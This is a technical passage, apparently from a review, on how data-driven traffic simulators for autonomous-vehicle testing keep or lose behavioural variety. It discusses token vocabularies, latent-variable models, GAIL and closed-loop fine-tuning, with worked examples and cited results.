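A token model replaces any movement outside its vocabulary with the nearest one inside. With cells 10 centimetres long and half a second per token, neighbouring tokens differ by about 0.2 m/s in average speed. A car can approximate a speed in between by alternating tokens, but this adds small accelerations that the real driver did not make. The error is more serious when the vocabulary lacks an emergency swerve, because no combination of gentle movements can reproduce it quickly enough. Adding cells next to recorded ones helps only if the swerve is close to a recorded movement.

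The way a simulator draws tokens can remove behaviour that the vocabulary contains. Simulators often draw only from the k most likely tokens, to avoid strange movements. Suppose that, at the merge where 10% of drivers refuse to yield, yielding is spread evenly over 60 tokens and refusing over 20. Each yielding token then has a probability of 1.5% and each refusing token 0.5%. If the simulator keeps only the top 32 tokens, its drivers will never refuse to yield, even though the network learned the right proportions.

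Training can instead widen the distribution. Many token models use label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability (10% in SMART and TrajTok) to tokens other than the recorded one. The standard method spreads this share evenly, while Zhang and colleagues give most of it to tokens close to the recorded movement. A model that perfectly matched the evenly smoothed targets would draw a token from that 10% at least once in 81% of eight-second rollouts, which helps to explain why simulators cut off unlikely tokens.

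### Continuous simulators

Lin and colleagues show that a token model is a mixture model in which every component is one fixed movement, usually with many components and a short horizon. A continuous mixture has fewer components but can adjust each one to the scene. Token models used to score higher, and Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the way token models' training data is prepared. Translating a recording into tokens moves the car slightly off its recorded path, so the model learns to continue from small deviations. Continuous mixtures trained on similar data matched or exceeded token models.

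Diffusion and flow simulators have no fixed set of components, but they have to learn which movements are physically possible. A vocabulary of movements taken from recorded cars contains almost no sideways sliding, while a continuous generator can easily produce it. *Flow-ERD* prevents cars from sliding by generating forward movement and changes of heading and passing them through a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, though pedestrians can also step sideways. The flow generates two seconds of movement in 16 steps, and the simulator carries out the first half-second before generating again.

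The same paper compares the families before any fine-tuning. The last column is Cross-Pair Diversity, the average distance between rollouts of the same scene.

| Simulator | Output | Realism | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | tokens from k-disks | 0.7807 | 0.166 |
| TrajTok | tokens from a grid | 0.7837 | 0.159 |
| UniMM | continuous mixture | 0.7812 | 0.151 |
| Flow-ERD | flow | 0.7836 | 0.186 |

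These results only partly support the argument in *Flow-ERD* that a finite vocabulary limits variety. The flow model's rollouts spread 17% more widely than TrajTok's at the same realism, and changing the other models' sampling settings did not close the gap. But the continuous mixture had the least spread, and TrajTok's broader vocabulary produced less spread than SMART's. The vocabulary is therefore probably not what limits the token models' variety here. How a model distributes probability over the available movements seems to matter more.

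### Two cars at a narrow gap

A policy can have the right proportions for every single driver and still produce collisions. Suppose that two cars approach a gap from opposite ends, and only one fits through at a time. In the recordings, car A goes first in 70% of encounters and car B in 30%. A simulator that draws each car's choice separately, from its own correct probabilities, produces these results in 100 encounters:

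| | A goes, B waits | B goes, A waits | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate draws | 49 | 9 | 21 | 21 |

Car A still goes in 70 encounters and car B in 30, so checking either car alone would reveal no error. But in 21 encounters both cars enter the gap. A car's marginal distribution gives the probabilities of its actions regardless of what the other car does, while the joint distribution gives the probabilities of each combination of actions. Both marginals are already exact here, so the error is in the joint distribution and better marginals cannot fix it.

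One solution is to let the agents choose in turn. The joint probability is p(A's choice) × p(B's choice | A's choice), so B can wait if A goes. This avoids listing every combination of choices, of which there would be 1,024 for ten cars with two options each. In Trajeglish, Philion and colleagues have the agents choose in turn within every tenth of a second. They found that this reduced collisions between vehicles, most clearly when the simulation started from a single instant. Once the model had seen more than four steps of motion, knowing the other agents' current choices helped little, because their recent movements were already enough to predict most of what they were about to do.

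If the tested vehicle chooses its action before the simulated drivers choose theirs, they can all respond to a movement that is only just beginning, which no person could do. This advantage is small when each step lasts a tenth of a second, but half-second steps could remove most of a driver's reaction time and make the simulated traffic unusually good at avoiding the tested vehicle.

In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) have agents choose their actions simultaneously every half-second, based on everyone's earlier movements. They note that drivers need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. At the gap, both cars may start forward in the same half-second, but each then sees the other moving and can stop. This depends on whether the model has learned how drivers resolve false starts, which may be rare in the recordings.

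Seff and colleagues tested how much the exchange matters by training a version in which agents had no access to each other's later movements. On pairs of interacting road users, this version's predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 0.040, compared with 0.029 for the joint version. In one example, this version predicted that a turning car would fail to make room for a crossing pedestrian.

Paths can also fit together for the wrong reason. When Seff and colleagues gave the model the other road user's entire future path, its main accuracy score rose by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% when they gave it only that road user's past movements at each step. But many of the predictions based on the entire path made no sense as reactions. Suppose an autonomous vehicle has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind moves off when the car in front does, so a model given a future path in which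 the autonomous vehicle moves forward will predict that the car in front moves too. A plan to drive straight into the stationary car would then look safe.

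## How do latent variables let a policy commit to one way of behaving?

A driver who starts to pass an obstacle on the left has to keep going left. A policy that can represent both swerves may still fail to do this if it chooses a direction again at every step. Suppose that getting round the obstacle takes ten steps, each step moves the car a tenth of a full swerve to the left or right, and the car clears the obstacle only if at least eight steps go the same way. If the policy picks left or right with equal probability at each step, the car hits the obstacle in 89% of rollouts.

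A policy that uses the car's position would do better. Every recorded driver who was well to the left went on to pass on the left, so a car that has drifted far enough left keeps moving left. But the position is little help near the middle of the road, where the choice matters most, and no help with lasting habits. For example, the drivers who hurry past two side streets approach the second one at the same speed as everyone else.

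One remedy is to make the choice once, at the start, and give the policy the result at every step. The choice is a latent variable z, a quantity that the recordings do not contain but that the model assumes lies behind them. For driving agents it is usually called the type, and it can stand for a goal, a driving style or simply "left". The distribution of rollouts becomes

$$p(\tau)=\int p(z\mid s_0)\,p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,dz.$$

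The type is outside the product, so it is drawn once and applies to the whole rollout. Suppose 30% of drivers get the type "in a hurry". They pass both side streets without slowing, and the rest slow at both. This removes the error caused by drawing separately at each street, which produced drivers who slowed at only one of them in 42% of rollouts.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Recordings do not come with types attached. A common way to learn them is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which trains an encoder, a prior and a policy together:

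1. The encoder reads a recorded trajectory, including what the driver did later, and outputs a bell curve q(z|τ) over possible types.
2. The training program draws a type z from this curve by multiplying random noise by the curve's standard deviation and adding its mean. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, the program can calculate how a change in the encoder would have changed z.
3. The policy receives z along with each recorded state and gives a probability to the recorded action.
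4. The prior receives only what is known at the start and outputs its own distribution of types, p(z|s₀).

Training then adjusts all three networks to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)\Big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_0)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}.$$

The reconstruction term is the usual cloning loss, except that the policy also receives the type, which the encoder infers using the driver's future behaviour. This term falls when the type helps predict the driver's actions. The KL term rises when the encoder's distribution over types differs from the prior's, which is computed without the future. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. With β = 1, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, so reducing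 it is an indirect way to do behavioural cloning with a model whose exact likelihood takes too much computation.

The encoder needs a recorded future as input, and a simulator has none. After training, the engineer therefore discards the encoder, draws types from the prior and passes them to the policy.

At the obstacle, a type with two values is enough. The encoder assigns every left swerve to one value and every right swerve to the other. Given the first value, the policy only has to represent swerves around −1, and a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 does this exactly. Even regression works, because the average of the left swerves is a left swerve. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for using latent variables, explaining that a multimodal problem becomes unimodal once the policy has a sampled plan.

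The prior now represents the variation between drivers, so it has to give the two values the right probabilities. If half of the drivers go left, the KL term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for every recording. If 70% go right, it averages 0.61 nats. In both cases, the average is the entropy of the choice, which is the average amount of information needed to specify which way a driver went.

### When the type carries too little information

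The policy uses the type only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the KL penalty. With two types and squared error as the reconstruction term, this trade-off can be solved exactly at the obstacle. As β rises, the encoder reduces the penalty by sometimes assigning a left swerve to the "right" type. Each type then represents a mixture of left and right swerves, and the policy steers at the average of that mixture. If we ignore the small variation within each swerve, this average is ±m, where m = tanh(2m/β).

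| β | Recordings given the wrong type | Steering | Information in the type (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | ±1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2% | ±0.96 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 11% | ±0.78 | 0.34 |
| 1.8 | 24% | ±0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2 or more | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Above about 1.8, the car hits the obstacle. At 2 and above, the type is pure noise and has no effect on the policy, which produces the same average as plain regression. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution is known in statistics as the posterior.

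Datres and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose that K modes are equally likely in a given state, and that the policy always reproduces the recorded mode when it gets its type from the encoder. The type must then contain enough information to identify the mode, which is ln K nats: 0.69 for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen. The average KL term can't be smaller than this information. It can't be very large either, because a policy that ignores the type has a KL term of zero and some reconstruction loss C, and the best trained model has to do at least as well. Together,

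$$\ln K\;\le\; I(A;Z\mid S)\;\le\;\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\beta},$$

where I(A; Z | S) is the information that the type contains about the action beyond what the state already reveals. Doubling β halves the information available, while the requirement stays the same.

If the policy may reproduce the wrong mode 10% of the time, the requirement drops to 0.37 nats for two modes and 0.95 for four. For two of their navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues calculated that β must then be below 1.25 on Circle, which has two routes, and below 0.36 on Sequential, which has four. They trained models with a range of values:

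| β | Circle: information about the route | Circle: success | Sequential: information about the route | Sequential: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 77% | 1.39 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 97% | 1.27 | 94% |
| 0.02 | – | – | 0.86 | 73% |
| 0.04 | – | – | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.31 | 0.11 | 17% | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

As the theory requires, no run with β above its limit kept the modes, but collapse began well below the limits. On Sequential, collapse was complete at about a ninth of the limit. A value of β above the limit can therefore be ruled out, but one below it isn't necessarily safe. Datres and colleagues give a rule of thumb, based on one training run with a low β, which recommends 0.125 for Circle and 0.014 for Sequential. Both values agree with the table. During training, if the KL term settles below the required information, that run can't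 reach the target.

ACT, a widely used robot policy with this design, has a default β of 10. Datres and colleagues conclude that this value is likely to produce unimodal policies. On Circle, it would leave at most 0.05 nats for the type, about a fifteenth of what is needed for two modes. They did not train a model with β = 10 in this comparison, but every Circle model with β from 0.62 to 4.99 had already lost both routes.

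A β of 10 is not too large in every implementation, though, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss. If the steering values at the obstacle were −10 and +10 instead of −1 and +1, squared errors would be 100 times larger and collapse would begin at β = 200. Summing errors over time steps instead of averaging them has a similar effect. An engineer would have to compare β with the loss of a policy that ignores the type, as Datres and colleagues did. A collapsed type could also go unnoticed on most robot benchmarks, where they estimated little more than one mode per state.

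A capable policy can make the type redundant even when β is moderate. At the two side streets, a policy without memory loses 0.61 nats at each street, 1.22 in total, because it has no information about who is in a hurry. A type that reveals this adds a penalty of 0.61β once, so using it lowers the total loss as long as β is below 2. But a policy with a memory of what the driver did at the first street loses 0.61 nats only once, so using the type lowers the total loss only if β is below 1. Lynch and colleagues, whose policy has a memory, found that setting β below 1 was enough to avoid collapse.

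### When the prior misses the encoder's types

A very small β causes a different problem, because it lets the encoder place types where the prior rarely draws them. Suppose the encoder places left swerves near z = −3 and right swerves near z = +3, while the prior is a standard bell curve around zero. The policy reconstructs every recording perfectly, but in use 95% of the types drawn from the prior fall between −2 and 2, where the policy has had no training. A smooth network will probably produce a path between the two swerves there and hit the obstacle. A larger β would have pulled the types towards the prior, since the KL term would be 6.3 nats with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each position.

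This may explain why β = 0.001 did worse than 0.01 on Circle. The type identified the route perfectly in both cases, but the KL term was 2.6 nats at β = 0.001 and 1.2 at 0.01, so the encoder's types were further from the prior's at the lower β.

Datres and colleagues measured the problem directly by giving trained policies types first from the encoder and then from the prior. The table gives the share of valid paths over all four navigation tasks.

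| Model | Types from the encoder | Types from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| KL-CVAE | 65% | 61% |
| LAT-Flow | 70% | 64% |
| Sinkhorn-CWAE | 69% | 57% |
| MMD-CWAE | 72% | 57% |

KL-CVAE is the model described above. Sinkhorn-CWAE and MMD-CWAE drop the penalty on each recording's type and instead compare the encoder's types, pooled over many recordings, with the prior's. Left and right swerves can then have completely different types without a penalty, as long as the prior covers both groups. This removes the limit on β but makes it harder to ensure that the prior covers the types the policy can use. When Datres and colleagues removed the extra measures that keep the types well spread, such as adding noise to them during training, the gap between encoder and prior grew to almost 60 percentage points on the tasks with 16 routes. LAT-Flow keeps the gap smaller by training a flow model as the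 prior, so the prior can learn whatever arrangement of types the encoder produces.

The gap was much larger in the block-pushing task Push-T, where the valid actions differ between images. Datres and colleagues trained Sinkhorn-CWAE with three priors. With a fixed bell curve, the block's final overlap with the target was almost zero. With a prior that depends on the image, it was 0.44, and when training also matched types to their images, it was 0.75. But the reconstruction error with the encoder's types was nearly the same for all three, so an engineer who checked only that error would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

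### From movement styles to simulated drivers

In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) used types to represent whole demonstrations. Their encoder compresses a complete trajectory into a type, a set of 20 or 30 numbers that represents what is distinctive about that demonstration. The policy receives the same type at every step.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded 1,200 ten-second demonstrations of a simulated two-legged walker, using 60 separately trained controllers that moved it forwards and backwards at different speeds. The CVAE alone reproduced some of the demonstrations but was unreliable, probably because small errors carried it into states that they did not cover. GAIL alone blended different gaits and produced much less variety. Wang and colleagues combined the two by giving the type to both of GAIL's networks, the policy and the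 one that scores the policy's behaviour. Each type then sets a separate imitation problem with roughly one mode, so GAIL's tendency to drop modes matters less. The combined method made the walker more reliable and brought its speed closer to that of the demonstration.

In these tests, the encoder produced each type from the demonstration to be copied. The tests show that a policy can keep to a given style, but not that types drawn from a prior would produce the styles in the right proportions. Wang and colleagues also found that types halfway between those of two demonstrations made a robot arm reach for a point halfway between the two targets. Such blending is useful for reaching, but it would cause a crash at the obstacle.

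Lynch and colleagues used the type more narrowly, to represent one way of getting from a starting state to a goal, and called it a latent plan. For example, a person who wants a ball in a cup might place it, toss it or bounce it in. They recorded about seven hours of people playing, without set tasks, with a simulated robot at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, buttons and a block. For training, they cut the recording into short random windows and treated the last state of each window as the goal. The encoder receives the whole window, while the prior receives only the first state and the goal.

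In use, a person supplies the goal, and the robot draws a plan from the prior, follows it for 32 steps (about a second), then draws another. One such policy succeeded in 85.5% of attempts at 18 tasks, compared with 70.3% for 18 policies that each learned one task from demonstrations. A version trained on the same play data without latent plans did worse, by up to 50 percentage points on some tasks. That comparison is good evidence that the plans help with varied data, but success rates don't measure whether the robot uses all the ways of reaching a goal, or how often it uses each.

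*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) applies the same design to traffic. Each road user has its own type, which represents its goals, style and anything else the recorded past does not reveal. The encoder infers the types from the true future, and the prior estimates them from the map and recent motion. The policy that turns types into movement is deterministic, so all the variety comes from the types. It processes all the types together, so in principle it can resolve conflicts. For example, if two cars at a narrow gap both get a type that favours going first, the policy can make one wait.

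Suo and colleagues also reduced the mismatch between encoder and prior. Their collision penalty uses types from the prior, so the policy is trained partly on the types it will receive in use. In 12-second simulations, 0.50% of agents collided, compared with 2.90% for an earlier model with similar types. The closest of 15 rollouts was on average 0.57 metres from the recording, compared with 1.33 metres for the earlier model. Most of the improvement came from training in closed loop. Every version they compared had types, so their experiments don't show how much the types contributed.

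TrafficSim's types also commit a driver only weakly, because the simulator draws new ones at every half-second step, 24 times in a 12-second rollout. Each draw produces a five-second plan, but the car follows only the first half-second of it. A car that has begun to turn will probably continue, because the policy receives its recent path. But nothing besides that path keeps a driver patient or hasty from one draw to the next.

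*BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the learned type with a position on the map. A network divides the area around a car into a grid and predicts the probability that the car will be in each cell a short time later. The simulator draws a cell as the goal, and a deterministic policy drives towards it. The goal can be read straight from the recording, so no encoder is needed. This avoids posterior collapse, because a goal always contains information, and training the grid with cross-entropy favours the true proportions. *Symphony* similarly uses routes as types, whereas *InfoGAIL* learns types by rewarding behaviour from which they can be recognised.

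A goal position doesn't specify how the driver gets there. If some drivers brake early and others late but all reach the same spot, they have the same type, and the deterministic policy averages their braking. Igl and colleagues point out that even a goal position can reveal events outside the driver's control, such as how long a light stayed red.

BITS then draws several goals, plans a path to each, predicts where the other cars will be, and filters the paths by picking the one with the lowest penalty for collisions and leaving the road. Xu and colleagues included this filter because recorded traffic contains almost no dangerous situations to learn from. They note that both penalties are zero for ordinary driving, so the filter should seldom interfere there. But it can change how often each behaviour occurs in the situations where a safety test is most sensitive to those frequencies. Suppose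 10% of drivers at a merge refuse to yield, and the filter predicts a collision for refusing but not for braking. The simulated driver then refuses only if every candidate path is a refusal, so refusals fall from 10% to 1% with two candidates and practically disappear with ten.

Some later models return to learned types but choose them from a fixed list. In *MRIC* (He and Li, 2024), the type is one entry in a codebook, a set of learned vectors that act as prototypes of behaviour. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians have separate codebooks. A network gives each entry a probability based on the current situation, and a deterministic policy turns the chosen entry into movement. He and Li use a codebook mainly because of the mismatch between encoder and prior. A continuous type drawn in use may be unlike any from training, whereas a codebook entry is always one of a limited set of vectors also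 used in training. The prior can still pick an entry that makes no sense in the current state.

Codebooks have training problems of their own. The codebook policy that Datres and colleagues tested had the highest success rate on both Corridor and Radial, the two tasks with 16 routes. But it averaged only 57% on Circle and 67% on Sequential, where KL-CVAE reached at least 94%, because some training runs collapsed completely. Datres and colleagues suspect the cause was learning the codebook and the policy at the same time. Their policy also picked codebook entries with equal probability regardless of the state, unlike MRIC's.

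MRIC also keeps each type for a stretch of time. He and Li observe that a lane change takes about five seconds and a simulation step a tenth of a second, so if a car drew a new type at every step, its type would change far more often than people change their minds. They use simple rules to decide when a car gets a new type, and they expect keeping types for longer to reduce posterior collapse as well. That fits the side-street calculation, in which a type becomes more worthwhile the more decisions it explains. A type that lasts for one manoeuvre keeps a car from wavering halfway through a lane change, but the driver's haste would have to last longer than that. If the car draws a new type between the two side streets, it can again slow at one and hurry past the other.

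## Does training in closed loop make simulated agents less varied?

A simulated driver that is given a type can keep a consistent style and still drive off the road. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2018) trained policies to imitate four rule-based drivers on a simulated oval racetrack: an aggressive one, a passive one, a fast one that left large gaps and a slow one that left small gaps. One policy, a variational autoencoder trained by cloning, held about the right speed for each style in 30-second rollouts but spent 76% of the time off the road because of covariate shift.

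Cloning also fails on recordings of real traffic. Igl and colleagues found that cloned drivers collided in 16.65% of ten-second scenes from Waymo's internal data, compared with 0.99% for the recordings. Over 20 seconds, the figures were 25.56% and 2.38%.

Closed-loop training runs the policy in the simulator and corrects what it does there, which reduces these failures. But once a simulated car has left its recorded path, no recording shows what a person would have done next. Each method needs a substitute for the missing demonstration, and the substitute may favour some ways of driving over others.

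### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In GAIL, the substitute is a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s) that a state s comes from a simulated agent and not from a recording. Igl and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[\log D_\phi(s)\big]+\mathbb E_{s\sim d_E}\big[\log(1-D_\phi(s))\big],$$

where d_θ is the distribution of states in the policy's rollouts and d_E the distribution in the recordings. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart, and the policy learns to reach states with a low D. Many versions also reward the policy for acting randomly, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, set out.

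For a given policy, the best discriminator is D(s) = d_θ(s)/(d_θ(s) + d_E(s)), where d_θ and d_E are the distributions of states visited by the policy and by real drivers. Substituting this into the objective gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus a constant. Without the bonus for randomness, the ideal policy therefore visits every state as often as real drivers do.

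At the hypothetical junction, 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn right. Suppose the policy drives both routes perfectly but turns right only 10% of the time. The best discriminator then gives D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56 for going straight on and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for turning right. A lower D is a better score for the policy, so training should make it turn right more often, until both values reach 0.5 at the correct proportions.

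This correction fails if the policy is bad at right turns. Suppose it almost always goes straight on, which gives D = 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59, and its few right turns are so clumsy that the discriminator gives them 0.9. Going straight on still gets the better score, even though the policy already does it too often. The policy therefore stops turning right, and without practice its turns never become convincing.

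A discriminator that scores single states can also miss errors in habits. For example, if a policy decides independently at each of the two side streets, the discriminator would output D = 0.5 everywhere, even though no recorded driver mixes habits that way.

Ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box. It tries actions and makes the ones that led to high discriminator scores more likely, which gives a noisy estimate of how to improve. In a driving simulator, however, a known formula gives the next position from the current position and the action. Model-based GAIL differentiates the discriminator's output through this formula to calculate how a slightly different movement would have changed the score. This gives precise small corrections, but the gradient for a car going straight contains little information about how good a right turn would be.

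On Waymo's internal data, Igl and colleagues found that model-based GAIL reduced collisions from 16.65% to 5.34%. The effect on variety was mixed. The closest of 16 rollouts was 3.95 metres from the recording on average, compared with 2.16 for cloning, which suggests a loss of coverage. But the curvature divergence, which compares how often simulated and recorded cars take each kind of turn, improved from 0.00282 to 0.00188. On the open Waymo dataset both measures got worse, with the curvature divergence rising from 0.00132 to 0.00414. These differences may not be due to adversarial training alone, because the cloned policy chose from a grid of actions while the GAIL policy used continuous actions.

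Kuefler and Kochenderfer report another kind of narrowing, in which their GAIL policy kept each driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving. They attribute this to GAIL's mode-seeking nature. A simpler explanation is that the policy received the current scene but no input specifying the driver's style. Once the effect of the starting speed had faded, it had little information about whether the driver was aggressive or passive. A cloned policy without a style input would have had the same problem.

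### InfoGAIL's codes

InfoGAIL gives the GAIL policy a type, called a code, at the start of each rollout. Another network, Q, tries to guess the code z from the resulting behaviour, and the policy earns a reward when Q guesses correctly. This reward comes from a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour:

$$I(z;\tau)=H(z)-H(z\mid\tau)\;\ge\;H(z)+\mathbb E\big[\log Q(z\mid\tau)\big].$$

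H(z) is the entropy of the codes. The bound is highest when Q always identifies the code, so maximising the bound trains the policy to behave differently for different codes.

The behaviours need not be the ones in the data, though. Suppose there are two equally likely codes, and the policy goes straight on slowly for one and quickly for the other. Q can identify the code every time, so the bound reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound would be the same if the policy went straight on for one code and turned right for the other. The mutual-information term thus labels differences that the policy already produces, and does not penalise a missing right turn. Only the discriminator could correct that, and it has the weakness described above.

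The term can also favour the wrong proportions. If the exit is the only visible difference between two equally likely codes, the term reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats only when half of the cars turn right. With the correct 30%, it can reach at most 0.27 nats. Drawing the codes in a 70/30 ratio would solve this, but the engineer would have to know the ratio in advance.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer measured how well codes matched the four driving styles, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. InfoGAIL scored 0.16. Their own version, Burn-InfoGAIL, which infers the code from a stretch of recorded driving just before the policy takes over, scored 0.38. In this version, Q also supplies the codes that it later has to predict. It learned to give every driver the same code, so its predictions were always right but the codes didn't distinguish the styles. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevented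 this by adding a reward for using all the codes equally. That suited their racetrack, where they assumed that the styles were equally common, but real driving styles are unlikely to be.

### Symphony's search and routes

Symphony, which Igl and colleagues published in 2022, uses a discriminator to select among rollouts while the simulation is running:

1. The simulator starts 16 copies of the same scene, or four during training. In each copy, the policy draws new actions every 0.2 seconds.
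2. The discriminator scores every controlled agent at every step.
3. Every two seconds, Symphony takes each agent's worst score since the last selection and adds these up for each copy. It deletes the worse half of the copies.
4. It duplicates the surviving copies to restore the original number, and the simulation continues.

This procedure is a beam search. During training, the surviving rollouts also serve as extra demonstrations for the cloned policy, so the policy learns from states it reaches itself.

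Repeated selection can turn a small bias into a large one. If a copy in which the car turns right is 20% less likely to survive each selection than one in which it goes straight, four selections reduce the share of right turns from 30% to 15%. Selection would reduce the variety within a scene even if the discriminator were unbiased, because a duplicated copy shares its past with the original.

Symphony chooses the exit before the search begins, so the search cannot make that choice less varied. A separate network assigns a probability to each route that the lanes allow, up to 200 of them, and samples one. This network learns from recorded routes by maximum likelihood, so its training does not favour routes that are easy to drive. All copies of a scene then use the same route, which the discriminator also receives. If the route turns right, the search can choose only among different ways of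 turning right.

The table shows the results for cloned policies, with standard errors over five training runs.

| Method | Collisions, internal data | Curvature divergence, internal data | Collisions, open data | Curvature divergence, open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.99% | – | 3.04% | – |
| Cloning | 16.65% | 2.82 ± 0.26 | 24.65% | 1.32 ± 0.28 |
| Cloning with routes | 17.25% | 1.38 ± 0.11 | 23.27% | 3.50 ± 1.25 |
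| Cloning with search | 1.84% | 5.28 ± 1.14 | 4.94% | 5.84 ± 1.02 |
| Cloning with both | 1.80% | 1.24 ± 0.14 | 4.86% | 2.82 ± 1.13 |

On the internal data, search removed most of the collisions but nearly doubled the curvature divergence. The histograms show that right turns had become too rare. Adding routes brought the divergence below its original level without increasing collisions. When Igl and colleagues doubled the length of the rollouts, and when they simulated eight agents instead of two, search again raised the divergence and routes lowered it. In both tests, however, routes brought back some of the collisions, raising the collision rate from 4.17% to 5.18% with eight agents.

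On the open dataset, Symphony's divergence of 2.82 is about half that of search alone but still twice that of plain cloning. Search may not be the cause of the remaining gap, because routes without any search gave 3.50. The network that samples routes had only 58,100 training scenes in the open dataset, compared with 1.1 million in the internal data, and may not have learned the proportions of routes as well. The large standard errors make it hard to be sure.

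The evidence that variety was lost is stronger for Symphony's search than for the other closed-loop methods discussed here, because the measure compares frequencies with those in the recordings and the effect appeared in all four settings. The evidence for the repair is narrower, because curvature depends mostly on which way a car turns, which the route determines. Two drivers on the same route may differ in whether they yield, and the search could still remove the less common choice. Igl and colleagues suggest extending the goals to include a driver's character.

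Search also causes a problem for safety tests. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that it lets later events influence which earlier actions are kept. If the tested vehicle hits a simulated car, the discriminator may give that copy of the simulation a bad score, and the search would then delete the collision that the test was meant to find.

### Fine-tuning close to the recording

Developers now usually train a traffic model by cloning, then fine-tune it in closed loop. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". At each step, the model lists its K most likely movements, and the training program carries out the one that ends nearest the recorded position. The program then trains the model to predict the movement that would bring the car back towards the recording,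 so the model learns to recover from errors it is likely to make. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, with CAT-K, a SMART model with 7 million parameters outperformed one with 102 million. CAT-K also reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9% for a policy that plans a single autonomous vehicle's movements.

In *ForSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that CAT-K struggles to capture several modes because each rollout follows only one. But different recordings follow different modes. At the junction, 70% of the recordings would supply targets that lead straight on and 30% would supply targets that lead right, so there is no obvious reason why CAT-K would change the proportions. It should, however, reduce the spread around each path, because its purpose is to teach a car that is, say, half a metre to the left of its recorded path to always move back towards it.

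*ForSim* also describes a clearer danger, which arises when a simulator starts several rollouts with different movements and then follows the most likely option at every step. The rollouts converge on the dominant mode because the policy corrects their initial differences as if they were small disturbances. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping each rollout close to the trajectory it began with.

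*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own rollouts as additional demonstrations. According to *Flow-ERD*, RoaD generates many rollouts of each scene and keeps those close to the recording. If every scene contributes the same number of rollouts, this filter preserves the proportions, and the new demonstrations still contain 30% right turns. But if the filter keeps every rollout within a fixed distance of the recording, it can reduce the share of right turns even when the model already has the correct proportions. A right turn then survives only if both the model and the recorded driver turned right, which happens 9% of the time, while both go straight 49% of the time. Right turns would make up only 16% of the new demonstrations, and further rounds would reduce that share again.

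### Reinforcement learning on the realism score

A model can also learn directly from the score of the Waymo competition. In RLFTSim, Ahmadi and colleagues run several rollouts of each scene and reward each one according to how much it contributes to the score of the group:

$$R_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{-j}-M_{-i}.$$

M₋ᵢ is the realism score calculated without rollout i. If leaving out rollout i lowers the score, that rollout gets a positive reward. A rollout can therefore be rewarded for matching a recording that the others did not match.

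This still doesn't guarantee the correct proportions. Suppose the score covers a single car at the junction and one of four rollouts turns right, which is close to the true share. That rollout receives +0.25 if the recorded driver also turned right and −0.25 if the recorded driver went straight. Since 70% of drivers go straight, a right turn receives −0.10 on average and going straight receives +0.03. Training would therefore push the model away from proportions that were almost correct. The effect is weaker in scenes with many scored agents, for the same reasons that apply to the score itself.

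Ahmadi and colleagues penalise the model's KL divergence from the original model, with a target of 0.01 nats. If this were a limit on the choice of exit, the share of right turns could fall from 30% to about 24%. The model could also drop a behaviour shown by 1% of drivers, since that would produce a divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A separate limit of this size for every half-second step would allow larger changes.

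In their experiments, the realism score rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while the distance from the recording to the closest rollout grew slightly, from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. Rewarding the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road made both worse, at 0.7786 and 1.346 metres. This fits the concern that a reward for safety alone makes traffic less realistic, but we can't tell from an average distance which behaviours changed.

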